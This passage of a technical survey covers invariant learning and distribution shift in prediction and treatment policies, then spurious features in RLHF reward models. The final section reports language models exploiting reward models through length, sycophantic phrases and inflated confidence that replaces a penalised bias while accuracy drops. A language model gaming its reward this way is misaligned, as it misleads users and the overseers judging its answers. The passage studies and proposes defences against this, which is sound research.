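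In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on intensive-care records, the artificial feature lowered pooled training's score to 0.31. IRM and V-REx did only slightly better, both scoring 0.35, which is still much worse than chance. When the researchers chose models using patients from an intermediate environment, IRM scored 0.73, pooled training 0.68 and V-REx 0.61, but the scores varied considerably between repetitions.

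They also tried a less obvious reversal by adding noise to each patient's recorded weight. The noise depended on whether the patient died, and this dependence had the opposite sign in the test. In the version where the dependence was weaker and the training regions were more similar, pooling and IRM both scored 0.39 and V-REx scored 0.37. More varied training regions improved the scores of most methods, including pooling. On the original records, where pooling already did well in the new region, a stronger invariance penalty lowered the score.

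### Text and image results from 2026

The most favourable recent results are for text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) combined three text collections with three sources of spurious correlation to make nine experiments. In one, they inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout a book review. The word matched the label in 70% of reviews in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test. A model trained on the pooled data classified 11.7% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 67.2% for a model trained with IRM.

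Another kind follows the structure of the dosing problem. A hidden binary cause affects the label in the same way in every environment and also determines a clue in the text. The clue is wrong about the cause in 1% of the texts in one training environment, 10% in the other, and all the test texts. IRM raised test accuracy from 24.4% to 69.9% on news articles with four possible topics, from 50.1% to 63.8% on book reviews, and from 62.2% to 69.1% on film descriptions.

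IRM beat pooling in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on texts like those in training. The advantage remained when the two training environments differed only slightly but disappeared when they were identical.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the reversed texts, although the other values they tried gave similar results in most cases. Second, the figures they used to choose λ conflict with their main results for the hidden cause. In those figures, pooling is ahead of IRM at every value of λ in that experiment, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

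The researchers also tested IRM on a real correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies. They selected biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, the hardest pair, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, still slightly worse than guessing.

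This success may be partly due to the set-up, in which Grunenwald and colleagues kept a pretrained language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on its 768 outputs. A large network with all its layers trained can fit every training label almost perfectly. When it does, its loss and the derivative in IRMv1's penalty are close to zero in every environment, whichever features it uses. The penalty then can't distinguish a network that uses the text from one that relies on the inserted words.

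On standard image benchmarks, IRM does worse than pooling. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, report results for four collections, with models chosen on the training environments:

| Collection | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 66.6% | 58.2% |
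| TerraIncognita (animals at camera traps) | 47.2% | 38.7% |
| DomainNet (objects in several visual styles) | 41.6% | 30.6% |
| Average | 59.8% | 52.2% |

These collections need not contain a reversal, so the results mainly show what the penalty can cost when a test does not reward it.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the drawback of requiring invariance grows with the number of environments, because a feature may be stable in some of them and not in others. Their theorem follows almost directly from the fact that each new environment adds constraints. It applies to methods that match the distribution of the representation for each label, a different condition from IRM's. Their alternative trains several sub-networks and matches distributions only between environments that use the same sub-network. It averaged 66.2% on these collections, compared with 61.9% for the same basic network with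 pooled training. An approach like this could keep a feature that most hospitals share, but it gives no assurance about a hospital outside those groups.

### Sequential decisions

In a course of treatment, each dose affects the patient's later blood tests, so the policy influences its own future observations. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state.

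Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) adapted IRM to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Policy Optimization*. They look for a representation on which a single rule for choosing actions is optimal in every training environment. Their method generalised better than standard training in a linear control problem, a simulation of a robot opening doors, and a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key to open a door and the key's colour changes between training and test.

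Requiring only that the best actions be the same across environments makes some unstable features harder to detect. When β1 = β2, hospitals with γ_e = 1 and γ_e = 0.5 have the same best doses, so bilirubin satisfies the condition. The condition would exclude bilirubin only if the training hospitals included one where the best dose was different. Being optimal in every training environment does not by itself guarantee anything about a new one.

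*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, by Amy Zhang, Clare Lyle and colleagues (2020), offers a stronger guarantee under a stronger assumption. In a block MDP, the learner sees observations such as camera images instead of the state, but each observation can come from only one state. The environments have the same states and dynamics but differ in how the states look. When the variables are observable, the method uses invariant causal prediction to find the variables that predict the reward, then the variables that predict those, and so on. For certain classes of environments, it finds with high probability exactly the variables that influence present or future rewards. For images, it trains a representation that predicts rewards and later states but does not reveal which environment the image came from.

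The guarantee relies on the assumption that each observation identifies the state. It does not cover a course of irinotecan treatment, because the enzyme is hidden and patients with the same bilirubin reading can have different enzymes. Liao and colleagues' method allows hidden confounders in sequential problems, but only for a specified target environment.

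## When excluding an unstable feature costs reward

Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that an unstable feature can still improve decisions in every environment if environments do not change the system too strongly. Suppose that γ_e lies between 0.9 and 1 in every hospital where the policy will be used. Bilirubin still belongs to no invariant set, because its link to the enzyme varies. But with β1 = 1, β2 = −1 and α_e = 0, a policy trained with bilirubin at γ_e = 1 earns a reward of 0.98 there and 0.96 at γ_e = 0.9, where it does worst. A policy that uses fitness alone earns 0.80. Excluding bilirubin therefore lowers the reward by at least a sixth in every hospital.

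An invariance test is more likely to cause this loss when the log is long and the test is sensitive. The correct weights on bilirubin at the two ends of the range are 0.497 and 0.500, so a test that compares average residuals would need more than two million patients from each hospital to detect the difference. The variance of the reward given both features differs more, at 1.55 and 1.50 on the reduced dose, and a test of variances would usually detect that with about 27,000 patients from each. A small p-value is evidence that a feature's relation to the reward changes, but the change may be too small to matter.

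### Worst case and average

Bilirubin at its full weight of 1/2 lowers the reward once γ_e falls below 0.25, but a policy can also give it less weight. Suppose a policy chooses the reduced dose when X2 + bX1 is positive. Its value in a hospital with coefficient γ is

V = 0.798 × (1 + bγ) / √(1 + b²(γ² + 1)).

For small b, the numerator changes in proportion to b and the denominator only in proportion to b², so a small positive weight helps where γ is clearly positive and hurts where γ is negative. If γ is never below 0.1, a weight of 0.1 beats exclusion in every hospital, by 0.004 at γ = 0.1 and by 0.07 at γ = 1. If γ can be 0 or take either sign, no weight beats exclusion in the worst case. In this model, the worst-case criterion therefore requires complete exclusion only if bilirubin can become useless or reverse direction.

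A decision maker who cares about the average hospital has less reason to exclude bilirubin. Let a share q of future hospitals have γ = −1 and the rest γ = 1. The policy trained at γ = 1 then earns an average of 0.98 − 0.65q, which is more than 0.80 as long as fewer than about 27% of hospitals have γ = −1. The best weight for the average is b = (1 − 2q)/2, which is zero only when half of the hospitals have γ = −1.

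When the correlation reverses in a tenth of the hospitals, the best weight is 0.4. Pooling gives the same weight if a tenth of the training patients come from reversed hospitals, so it maximizes average reward when the training hospitals are representative. This policy earns 0.92 on average but only 0.42 in the reversed hospitals, where a policy using fitness alone would earn 0.80.

### Causal features against all features

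Whether to exclude an unstable feature depends on how often reversals occur in practice, and the evidence on that is indirect. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the advice to rely on causes of the outcome, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each divided into its own environments. They classified each task's features by hand, based on published research. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue, and arguably causal if it plausibly influences the outcome or if influence may run both ways. In the diabetes task, for example, education and past smoking are causal, obesity is arguably causal, and high blood pressure is an effect of the disease.

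Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error, both in the training environments and in new ones. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in new environments than models with only causal features. Adding even effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had such features. IRM and risk extrapolation needed several training environments, which eight tasks provided. They did not beat a standard model with the arguably causal features in any of those eight.

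This is strong evidence against using only known causes, but applying an invariance criterion doesn't mean doing that. The causal sets were often small, such as 4 of 23 features for predicting income and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome.

Nastl and Hardt also checked for harmful features more directly, by drawing 500 random subsets of the features in each task. If one feature's correlation had reversed badly, some of the subsets without it should have beaten the full set. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. All the better subsets lacked the feature that recorded which skill the question tested, and that skill almost certainly influences the answer.

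A possible explanation, similar to the earlier result on pooling, is that if environments differ only in how common each type of case is, the best prediction for each type is the same in all of them.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the features labelled causal were often the unstable ones. They examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. In the income task, many features not labelled causal had nearly the same relation to the outcome in every environment, but the relation changed a great deal for race and place of birth, which were labelled causal. They conclude that either the labels are wrong or unrecorded causes confound these features. Their objection weakens the study as a test of causal theory, but it supports the practical finding that the non-causal features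 in these data were mostly safe to use.

They also simulate a case in which causal features do better. The outcome is ax + s(b·r) plus noise, where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. A model with all the features does better than one with only x if s is still 1 in the test, and worse if s is −1. If r is independent of x and has mean zero, leaving r out adds s² times the variance of b·r to the squared error, and using it with the training weights adds (1 − s)² times that variance. The full model is therefore better when s is above 1/2, and excluding r reduces the error once the relation has lost more than half its strength, even if it never reverses.

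Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of using all features to hidden confounding. If a cause of the outcome is missing from the features, other features that carry information about it can partly replace it, even if they don't affect the outcome themselves. In their experiments on the same kind of data, gradient-boosted trees had an average accuracy in new environments of 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. For a neural network the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%, so adding the features that were not even arguably causal slightly lowered its accuracy.

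Their direct measurements of the problem are less convincing. They estimate how much information the environment adds about the outcome once the features are known, and get about 2 in seven of eight datasets. That quantity cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so the estimates do not reliably measure the size of the shift.

Some reversals probably matter for decisions. Nastl and Hardt name predicting pneumonia deaths among patients outside hospital as one of two tasks where causal methods may be useful. In hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively. A policy that sent asthma patients home as low-risk would remove the treatment that produced the association.

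### What standard benchmarks leave out

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this pattern and the success of pooling occur because the benchmarks lack shifts that would penalise spurious features. If so, pooling's good results on these benchmarks are no evidence that it would still work if a feature's correlation with reward reversed. They are still some evidence that harmful reversals are uncommon, because many of the benchmarks contain real differences between places or periods, and frequent harmful reversals would have shown up in them.

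Averages can hide such reversals, however. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method that searches the test data for groups of examples on which the usual positive relation does not hold, and they found such groups in widely used benchmarks. Such a search will find some unfavourable examples in almost any data, so the important part of their result is that the examples have something recognisable in common. A policy that does well on average in a new hospital could likewise be failing one identifiable group of patients.

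In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where the relation between the two kinds of performance is negative even without selecting examples. Their main case is Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every pretrained network, more training tended to raise accuracy slightly on familiar hospitals and lower it on the new one.

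Teney and colleagues also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features, to see a wider range of models. Some of these were more accurate than ordinary models at the new hospital and less accurate at the familiar ones. An analyst who selected models by accuracy at the familiar hospitals would have discarded them. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse relations between the two kinds of accuracy, of varying strength. The pattern disappeared when the researchers kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, which suggests how earlier studies could have missed it.

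An inverse relation can occur without a feature whose correlation reverses. In the paper's theoretical model, as in the introductory example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the spurious feature is the outcome plus noise, so its correlation with the outcome never changes sign. A model that relies too heavily on this feature still does worse in environments where the feature is noisier.

Larger datasets may make this problem more visible. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on eight real tasks, such as predicting delivery times and flight delays, with up to about ten million examples. More data usually improved performance in both familiar and later periods. But on several tasks, beyond roughly a million examples, neural networks chosen for their accuracy in familiar periods kept improving there while getting worse in later ones. When Rubachev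 and colleagues chose the networks using data from later periods, performance there generally held steady or improved. Boosted trees were less sensitive to which data was used for selection. The features were the same in both cases, so better model selection can sometimes prevent the loss without excluding any of them.

### Anchor regression and shifts of bounded size

Between using a feature fully and excluding it lies anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced for linear models. Reddy and colleagues describe it as a balance between using all features and using only causal ones. When the anchors are environment labels, and all variables have an overall mean of zero, it chooses the coefficients that minimise

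variance of the residuals within environments + λ × variance of the average residual between environments.

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary pooled regression. A larger λ penalises predictions that are too high on average in one environment and too low in another. The solution minimises the worst-case squared error over shifts in the same directions as those in training and up to √λ times as large.

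Suppose γ_e is 1 in every hospital, but laboratories calibrate their equipment differently, so bilirubin readings are U + s_e + ε_1, where s_e is +1 in one training hospital and −1 in the other. On the reduced dose, with β1 = 1, the best weight on bilirubin is 1/(2 + λ), which is 1/3 for pooling and 1/6 for λ = 4. The table gives the mean squared error in a new hospital, by the size of its calibration shift.

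| Weight on bilirubin | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (pooling) | 1.67 | 2.00 | 12.67 |
| 1/6 (anchor regression, λ = 4) | 1.75 | 1.83 | 4.50 |
| 0 (exclusion) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With λ = 4, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 2, where anchor regression beats both alternatives. Exclusion is much better at a shift of 10. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance how much larger future shifts could be than those in the log. In simulations similar to Rothenhäusler and colleagues', Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features were the most accurate choice only when the shift was strong.

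Anchor regression protects against shifts in a feature's level, but not against changes in γ_e, including those that reverse the feature's correlation with reward. In the original dosing model, average bilirubin is zero in every hospital, whatever the value of γ_e. Changing the weight on bilirubin therefore doesn't affect any hospital's average residual, so the penalty leaves the pooled weight unchanged even when λ is very large.

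### A few outcomes from the new environment

A small sample of outcomes from the new hospital can show which sign the correlation has there. In their paper on effect-invariance, Saengkyongam and colleagues propose combining such a sample with the stable effects learned in training, an approach they call few-shot generalisation. The stable effects leave less to estimate from the sample, because the new hospital's treatment effect, averaged over patients who share the same stable features, must equal the effect already learned from the training hospitals.

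In the dosing model with β1 = 1 and β2 = −1, the effect of the full dose given both features is −2x2 − 2kx1, where k = γ_e/(γ_e² + 1). The training hospitals supply the fitness term, so only k is unknown. The new hospital can estimate it in four steps:

1. Assign doses by coin toss to a small group of patients.
2. Reverse the sign of the reward for those on the full dose, so that every patient's adjusted reward is X2 + U plus noise.
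3. Subtract X2.
4. Fit a line through zero that predicts the remainder from bilirubin. Its slope is the estimate of k.

If the hospital has γ_e = −1 and tests 25 patients, the estimate has the wrong sign less than once in 200 attempts. The resulting policy gets an average reward of about 0.96, compared with 0.80 for a policy based on fitness alone and 0.33 for the policy from the old hospital. However, some of the 25 patients receive the worse dose.

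The minimum sample size depends on how much the candidate rules differ. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear prediction. The analyst has M candidate feature sets that might be invariant, trains a predictor on each with plentiful data from the old environment, and has n outcomes from the new one. In the paper's example, doctors predict skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. One symptom depends on skin tone, and a second may or may not have changed, so the two candidate sets are those with and without the second symptom.

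Whether a procedure can reliably match the best candidate depends on the margin, which is how much larger another candidate's squared error is than the best one's in the new environment. If every margin is above a multiple of log(M)/n, their procedure can match the best candidate, provided the old data are plentiful enough and the distribution of the features has not changed too much. If the margins are smaller, no algorithm can do so reliably. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error in the new sample may require much larger margins, of order 1/√n.

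In the dosing model, X2 + 0.5X1 and X2 are two possible predictors for patients on the reduced dose. At γ_e = −1, their errors are 3.5 and 2.0, a difference large enough to detect with a small sample. At γ_e = 0.25, their errors are 2.02 and 2.00. A small sample is not enough to tell which is better, but choosing the worse one raises the error by only 0.02.

### Adapting a feature without new outcomes

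Sometimes a stable feature can reveal the new sign without any outcomes. Eastwood and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2023. It uses the predictions of a stable classifier as provisional labels to relearn how the unstable feature relates to the outcome. On Colored MNIST, where the shape is right 75% of the time everywhere and the colour 10% of the time in the test environment, it would work as follows:

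1. Train a classifier that uses only the shape. The training labels show that it is right 75% of the time.
2. In the new environment, count how often the colour agrees with this classifier. The answer is 30%, because the two agree when both are right (0.10 × 0.75) and when both are wrong (0.90 × 0.25).
3. Correct for the classifier's errors. If the colour is right with probability p, the two agree with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, so a rate of 30% means that p is 0.1.
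4. Combine the two features using the corrected figure. A colour that is wrong 90% of the time is right 90% of the time once reversed, so following the reversed colour raises accuracy from 75% to 90%.

The main condition, according to Reddy and colleagues, is that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. The third step relies on this condition because the formula for agreement would be wrong without it. They add that pooled training remained competitive with this method on a real medical dataset not designed for the problem.

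Fitness and bilirubin do not meet this condition. Among patients with the same dose and reward, fitter patients tend to have a less favourable enzyme, which links fitness to bilirubin. Fitness alone carries no information about the enzyme, so we cannot infer the sign of γ_e from it.

The new hospital can estimate γ_e from blood tests alone, because γ_e is the covariance between bilirubin and the central laboratory's enzyme measurement, X3 = U + ε_3. At γ_e = −1, a policy that uses fitness, the laboratory's measurement and bilirubin with the corrected sign earns a reward of 1.03, compared with 0.98 without bilirubin. The gain is small because the laboratory's stable measurement already provides much of the information about the enzyme.

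### Specifying in advance what can change

Other methods describe the possible environments instead of testing for invariance. A common way to learn policies is to consider every distribution within a certain statistical distance of the training data and optimise for the worst one. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, object that this set includes impossible cases, such as patients with negative ages, which makes policies too cautious.

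One alternative to distance-based methods starts from a causal graph and tests which variables' equations differ between parts of the data. It fits those equations separately in each part, such as each city, and uses the smallest and largest values of each coefficient as bounds. An optimiser finds the coefficients within these bounds that are worst for a given policy, and the learning version finds the policy with the best worst-case performance. In experiments, this approach gave more accurate worst-case estimates than distance-based methods, particularly when the range of possible mechanisms was wide.

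The strongest assumption is that the analyst can identify the direct causes of every variable whose equation is uncertain. The hidden enzyme violates this assumption because bilirubin's equation includes U. An analyst could instead bound the slope between reward and bilirubin, but bounds taken from the data would not include a reversal. Hospitals with γ_e = 1 and γ_e = 0.5 have slopes of 0.5 and 0.4, so the worst-case slope would still be positive. If an expert suspected a reversal and extended the range to −0.5, the best worst-case policy would ignore bilirubin, but that exclusion would come from the expert's judgement about what is possible.

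Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, apply a similar idea to sequences of decisions. In their state-confounded decision process, a hidden cause links parts of the observed state. For example, a self-driving car may learn that traffic is heavy during the day and light at night, because human activity usually follows the sun, and then fail when a special event fills the roads at night. In the robust version, the goal is to find the policy that does best when the distribution of the hidden cause can change by a limited amount.

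In a small example from their theory, one of two first actions leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other leads to none, and the hidden cause determines which is which. If the hidden cause can shift far enough, always choosing the action that was right in training guarantees a total reward of at most 1 + (T − 1)/4 over T steps, while choosing by coin toss guarantees 1 + (T − 1)/2. As with bilirubin, protecting against a reversed relation can require the policy to give up the information from training.

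Ding and colleagues trained a simulated robot to lift blocks when the red block was always on the right and the green one always on the left, then swapped the sides. A standard learning method failed after the swap, but theirs succeeded. Their method does not need several training environments, but it must learn a causal model of how each part of the state affects the next state and the reward. It also needs a limit on how far the hidden cause can shift. Unlike in the dosing problem, the reward depends only on the observed state and the action, so the hidden cause never changes the immediate reward of an action in a given state.

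The transport method of Liao and colleagues, which targets one specified environment, requires the most knowledge. The analyst needs a causal graph that marks which equations differ between each source and the target. If, after the arrows into the action are removed, a set of features blocks every path from these marks to the reward, the effect of an action given those features carries over directly from source to target. This condition is close to the definition of an invariant set, but the analyst reads it from the graph instead of testing it. When a hidden cause also influenced the logged actions, the method needs more variables, such as an instrument or a proxy for that cause. It then picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value estimate, so gaps in the data count against a policy.

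This knowledge lets the analyst combine trial data with data from the target hospital. Suppose a trial recorded the enzyme, fitness, dose and reward, and the target hospital measures the enzyme in a sample of its own patients. The trial gives the expected reward for each dose given the enzyme and fitness, which is the same everywhere, and the sample shows how the enzyme relates to bilirubin at the target hospital. Averaging the trial's reward estimates over the enzyme levels that occur at each bilirubin reading gives the expected reward for that reading there. With enough patients in both the trial and the sample, a hospital with γ_e = −1 could use bilirubin with the correct sign and earn 0.98 instead of 0.80 before observing any outcomes of its own.

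## Spurious features in reward models for language models

In the dosing problem, the hospital observes the reward. Developers of language models usually have no such reward for an open-ended answer, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters tend to pick longer or more flattering answers, length and flattery become part of what the language model learns to maximise.

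Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, treat this as a contextual bandit. The prompt x takes the place of the features, and the answer a is the action. The usual Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers answer a1 to answer a2 as

σ(r(x, a1) − r(x, a2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

Training picks the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels, so comparisons reveal only differences between answers, the same quantity that effect-invariance concerns. The language model π then maximises

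E[r(x, a)] − β × (distance of π from the starting model).

Unlike bilirubin, an answer's length is part of the action, so the policy can change it. Suppose length equals quality plus noise, where quality and noise each have variance one. An answer 2 units longer than average is then 1 unit better on average, just as a bilirubin reading of 2 indicated an expected U of 1. But padding an answer by 2 units does not improve it.

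For reward models, the environments can be kinds of prompt, groups of raters (in practice often whole datasets), or answers from before and after optimisation.

### Where preferences weaken and where they reverse

Most measurements of length show a preference that varies in strength but keeps its sign. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares three datasets on a scale where positive values mean raters favour a trait. Verbosity scores 0.34, 0.26 and 0.16. Politeness scores about 0.15 in two of the datasets and 0.01 in the third.

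The prompt also affects how much length matters. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a one-standard-deviation increase in one measure of the prompt raises the win rate of a longer answer from 60% to 66%. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that length has a larger effect when prompts are long or topics are controversial, and that the effect keeps the same sign in later turns of a conversation.

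*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models for answers about images on three datasets, and the correlation between length and preference changes sign across them. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in one dataset, 59.8% in another and 31.5% in the third, POVID. POVID's makers created the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones, which probably explains the difference. A reward model trained on POVID ranked every held-out POVID pair correctly, but only 47.8% of pairs in one of the other datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

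In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that the same trait can raise an answer's chance of being preferred in one dataset and lower it in another. For 10,000 pairs of answers per dataset, a language model marked which answer showed more of a trait, and the researchers estimated how the trait affected the choice between them, controlling for length. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where users vote between models, but lower it in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. LMArena users strongly favour an informal tone, while raters in the PRISM dataset disfavour it more than any other trait in the comparison.

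Such a reversal does not prove that the trait is spurious. A joke may be a better answer on Reddit, and if so, a policy that knows its audience should use that information. Emphasis on sustainability is a clearer example of a spurious trait. It lowers an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points in the Community Alignment dataset, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model that learned to penalise the topic could mark down good answers to prompts where it matters.

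A feature's correlation with reward can also change sign between individual raters. Most raters in Community Alignment prefer lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this difference because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it assumes that all raters share the same preferences.

In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, preference was negatively associated with safety-critical quality, and the preferred answers were systematically longer. A reward model that predicted these preferences perfectly would still be a poor measure of safety.

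### Answers before and after optimisation

Removing one spurious feature from a reward can make a language model exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a reward with a length penalty. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

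The association between confidence and correctness weakened but did not reverse. The probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 means no association.

Correcting reward models for length can leave the correlation between reward and length negative on some kinds of prompt and positive on others. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction to five reward models. On general instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation became negative for four of the models. On mathematics problems, it was positive for all five.

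They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. To prove this, they construct several starting models for which these scores are identical but the results of optimisation differ. The remedy is to measure both quality and other suspect features in the answers the optimised model writes.

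### Making the reward independent of a named factor

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want a reward model whose score for an answer would stay the same if a spurious factor Z, such as length, had been different. Nobody can observe the same answer at another length, so they impose a condition that they derive from a causal graph and can check in data: the score must be statistically independent of Z. They sort answers into bins by Z and minimise

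−E[log σ(r(x, a_w) − r(x, a_l))] + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′).

The first term is the usual loss, where a_w is the preferred answer and a_l is the rejected one. The sum runs over pairs of bins, and P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. An unconditional version compares bins using all their answers, and a conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

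To test the method on flattery, the researchers put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and before the rejected answer in the rest. They then trained language models on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With a standard reward model, all 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% for the unconditional version and 19.8% for the conditional one. (The paper's text also describes the measure as whether any of the 50 contained it.)

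The conditional version probably did better because of how the data was designed. In the training data, 80% of answers with the phrase are preferred, compared with 20% of those without it. Even a perfect reward model would therefore score answers with the phrase higher on average, and the unconditional penalty would penalize the model for that difference.

For another test, the researchers selected reviews so that every positive training review involved a particular concept, such as food. The table averages the results over three concepts per collection. Accuracy covers only reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average absolute effect of the concept on predictions.

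| Reviews | Standard: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias | Unconditional: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70%, 13.9 | 99%, 0.6 | 98%, 3.8 |
| IMDB | 74%, 18.2 | 58%, 6.2 | 88%, 11.7 |
| Amazon shoes | 67%, 9.9 | 82%, 1.8 | 65%, 2.3 |

The conditional version reduced bias most in all three collections, but on IMDB it lost 16 points of accuracy. On length, both versions had higher win rates than a standard reward model with a length penalty.

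### Rewriting answers along causal attributes

Wang and colleagues' method cannot remove a factor that nobody has named. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead ask a language model to list what should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, then adds two kinds of training pair:

- For causal pairs, the language model rewrites an answer to make one listed attribute better or worse, and the better version gets the label "preferred".
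- For neutral pairs, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie.

This method does not require anyone to identify or alter a spurious attribute. A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the causal pairs alone could teach the model to favour length. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, they are equally useless, and labelling them a tie teaches the model to ignore the difference in length.

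The loss adds a term for the ties to the usual preference loss:

−Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

Here Δ is the difference between the two scores. The first sum covers the original and causal pairs, and the second covers the ties, whose loss is lowest when Δ is 0. In the paper, the second term has the opposite sign, which would favor large differences between tied answers.

On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank answers correctly, the largest model averaged 87.8% with Crome, 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method. Compared with ordinary training, Crome raised safety accuracy from 77.5% to 87.1% and reasoning accuracy from 85.9% to 94.4%. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 meaning-preserving changes to the test inputs, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Training on causal pairs without ties gave worse results.

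An accompanying theorem gives an error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. But it assumes that changing a causal attribute does not change the spurious ones, and this assumption fails in the example of clarity and length. The method also depends on the language model's list of causal attributes. If the list wrongly included a confident tone, training on the causal pairs would lead the reward model to score confident answers higher.

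### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, require neither a named factor nor rewritten answers. Their network converts its internal representation of a prompt and answer into two parts, z_c for causal information and z_n for the rest, and calculates the reward from z_c alone. It minimises

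L_pref + λ1 K_c + λ2 L_rec + λ3 K_n − λ4 L_adv.

L_pref is the usual preference loss. K_c and K_n limit how much information each part carries. L_rec is the error in reconstructing the original representation from both parts, which discourages the network from discarding information. L_adv is the loss of an adversary, a second predictor trained to predict preferences from z_n. The rest of the network is trained to increase this loss.

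On unfamiliar dialogue datasets, the method ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 59.7% for a standard reward model. Language models trained on the method's reward answered 89.6% of unfamiliar mathematics problems correctly, compared with 83.1% for those trained on the standard reward. The standard reward model gave longer mathematics answers lower scores, although reward models usually score longer answers higher. The new reward model's average score barely changed with length.

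The researchers also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers. In the test, they added it to 30% of both. The standard model's accuracy on familiar dialogue was 59.2%, compared with 70.6% when both training and test data were clean. The new method's accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 72.3% when both were clean. The phrase was uninformative in the test because it was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, but its correlation with preference did not reverse.

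The objective does not fully explain this robustness. The phrase alone would predict 80% of the training choices, so the adversary should remove it from z_n. The reconstruction term then favours keeping it in z_c, where it can affect the reward. The limit on information in z_c may help, but the objective does not distinguish a cause of preference from a stable spurious predictor of it.

### Named attributes and varied environments

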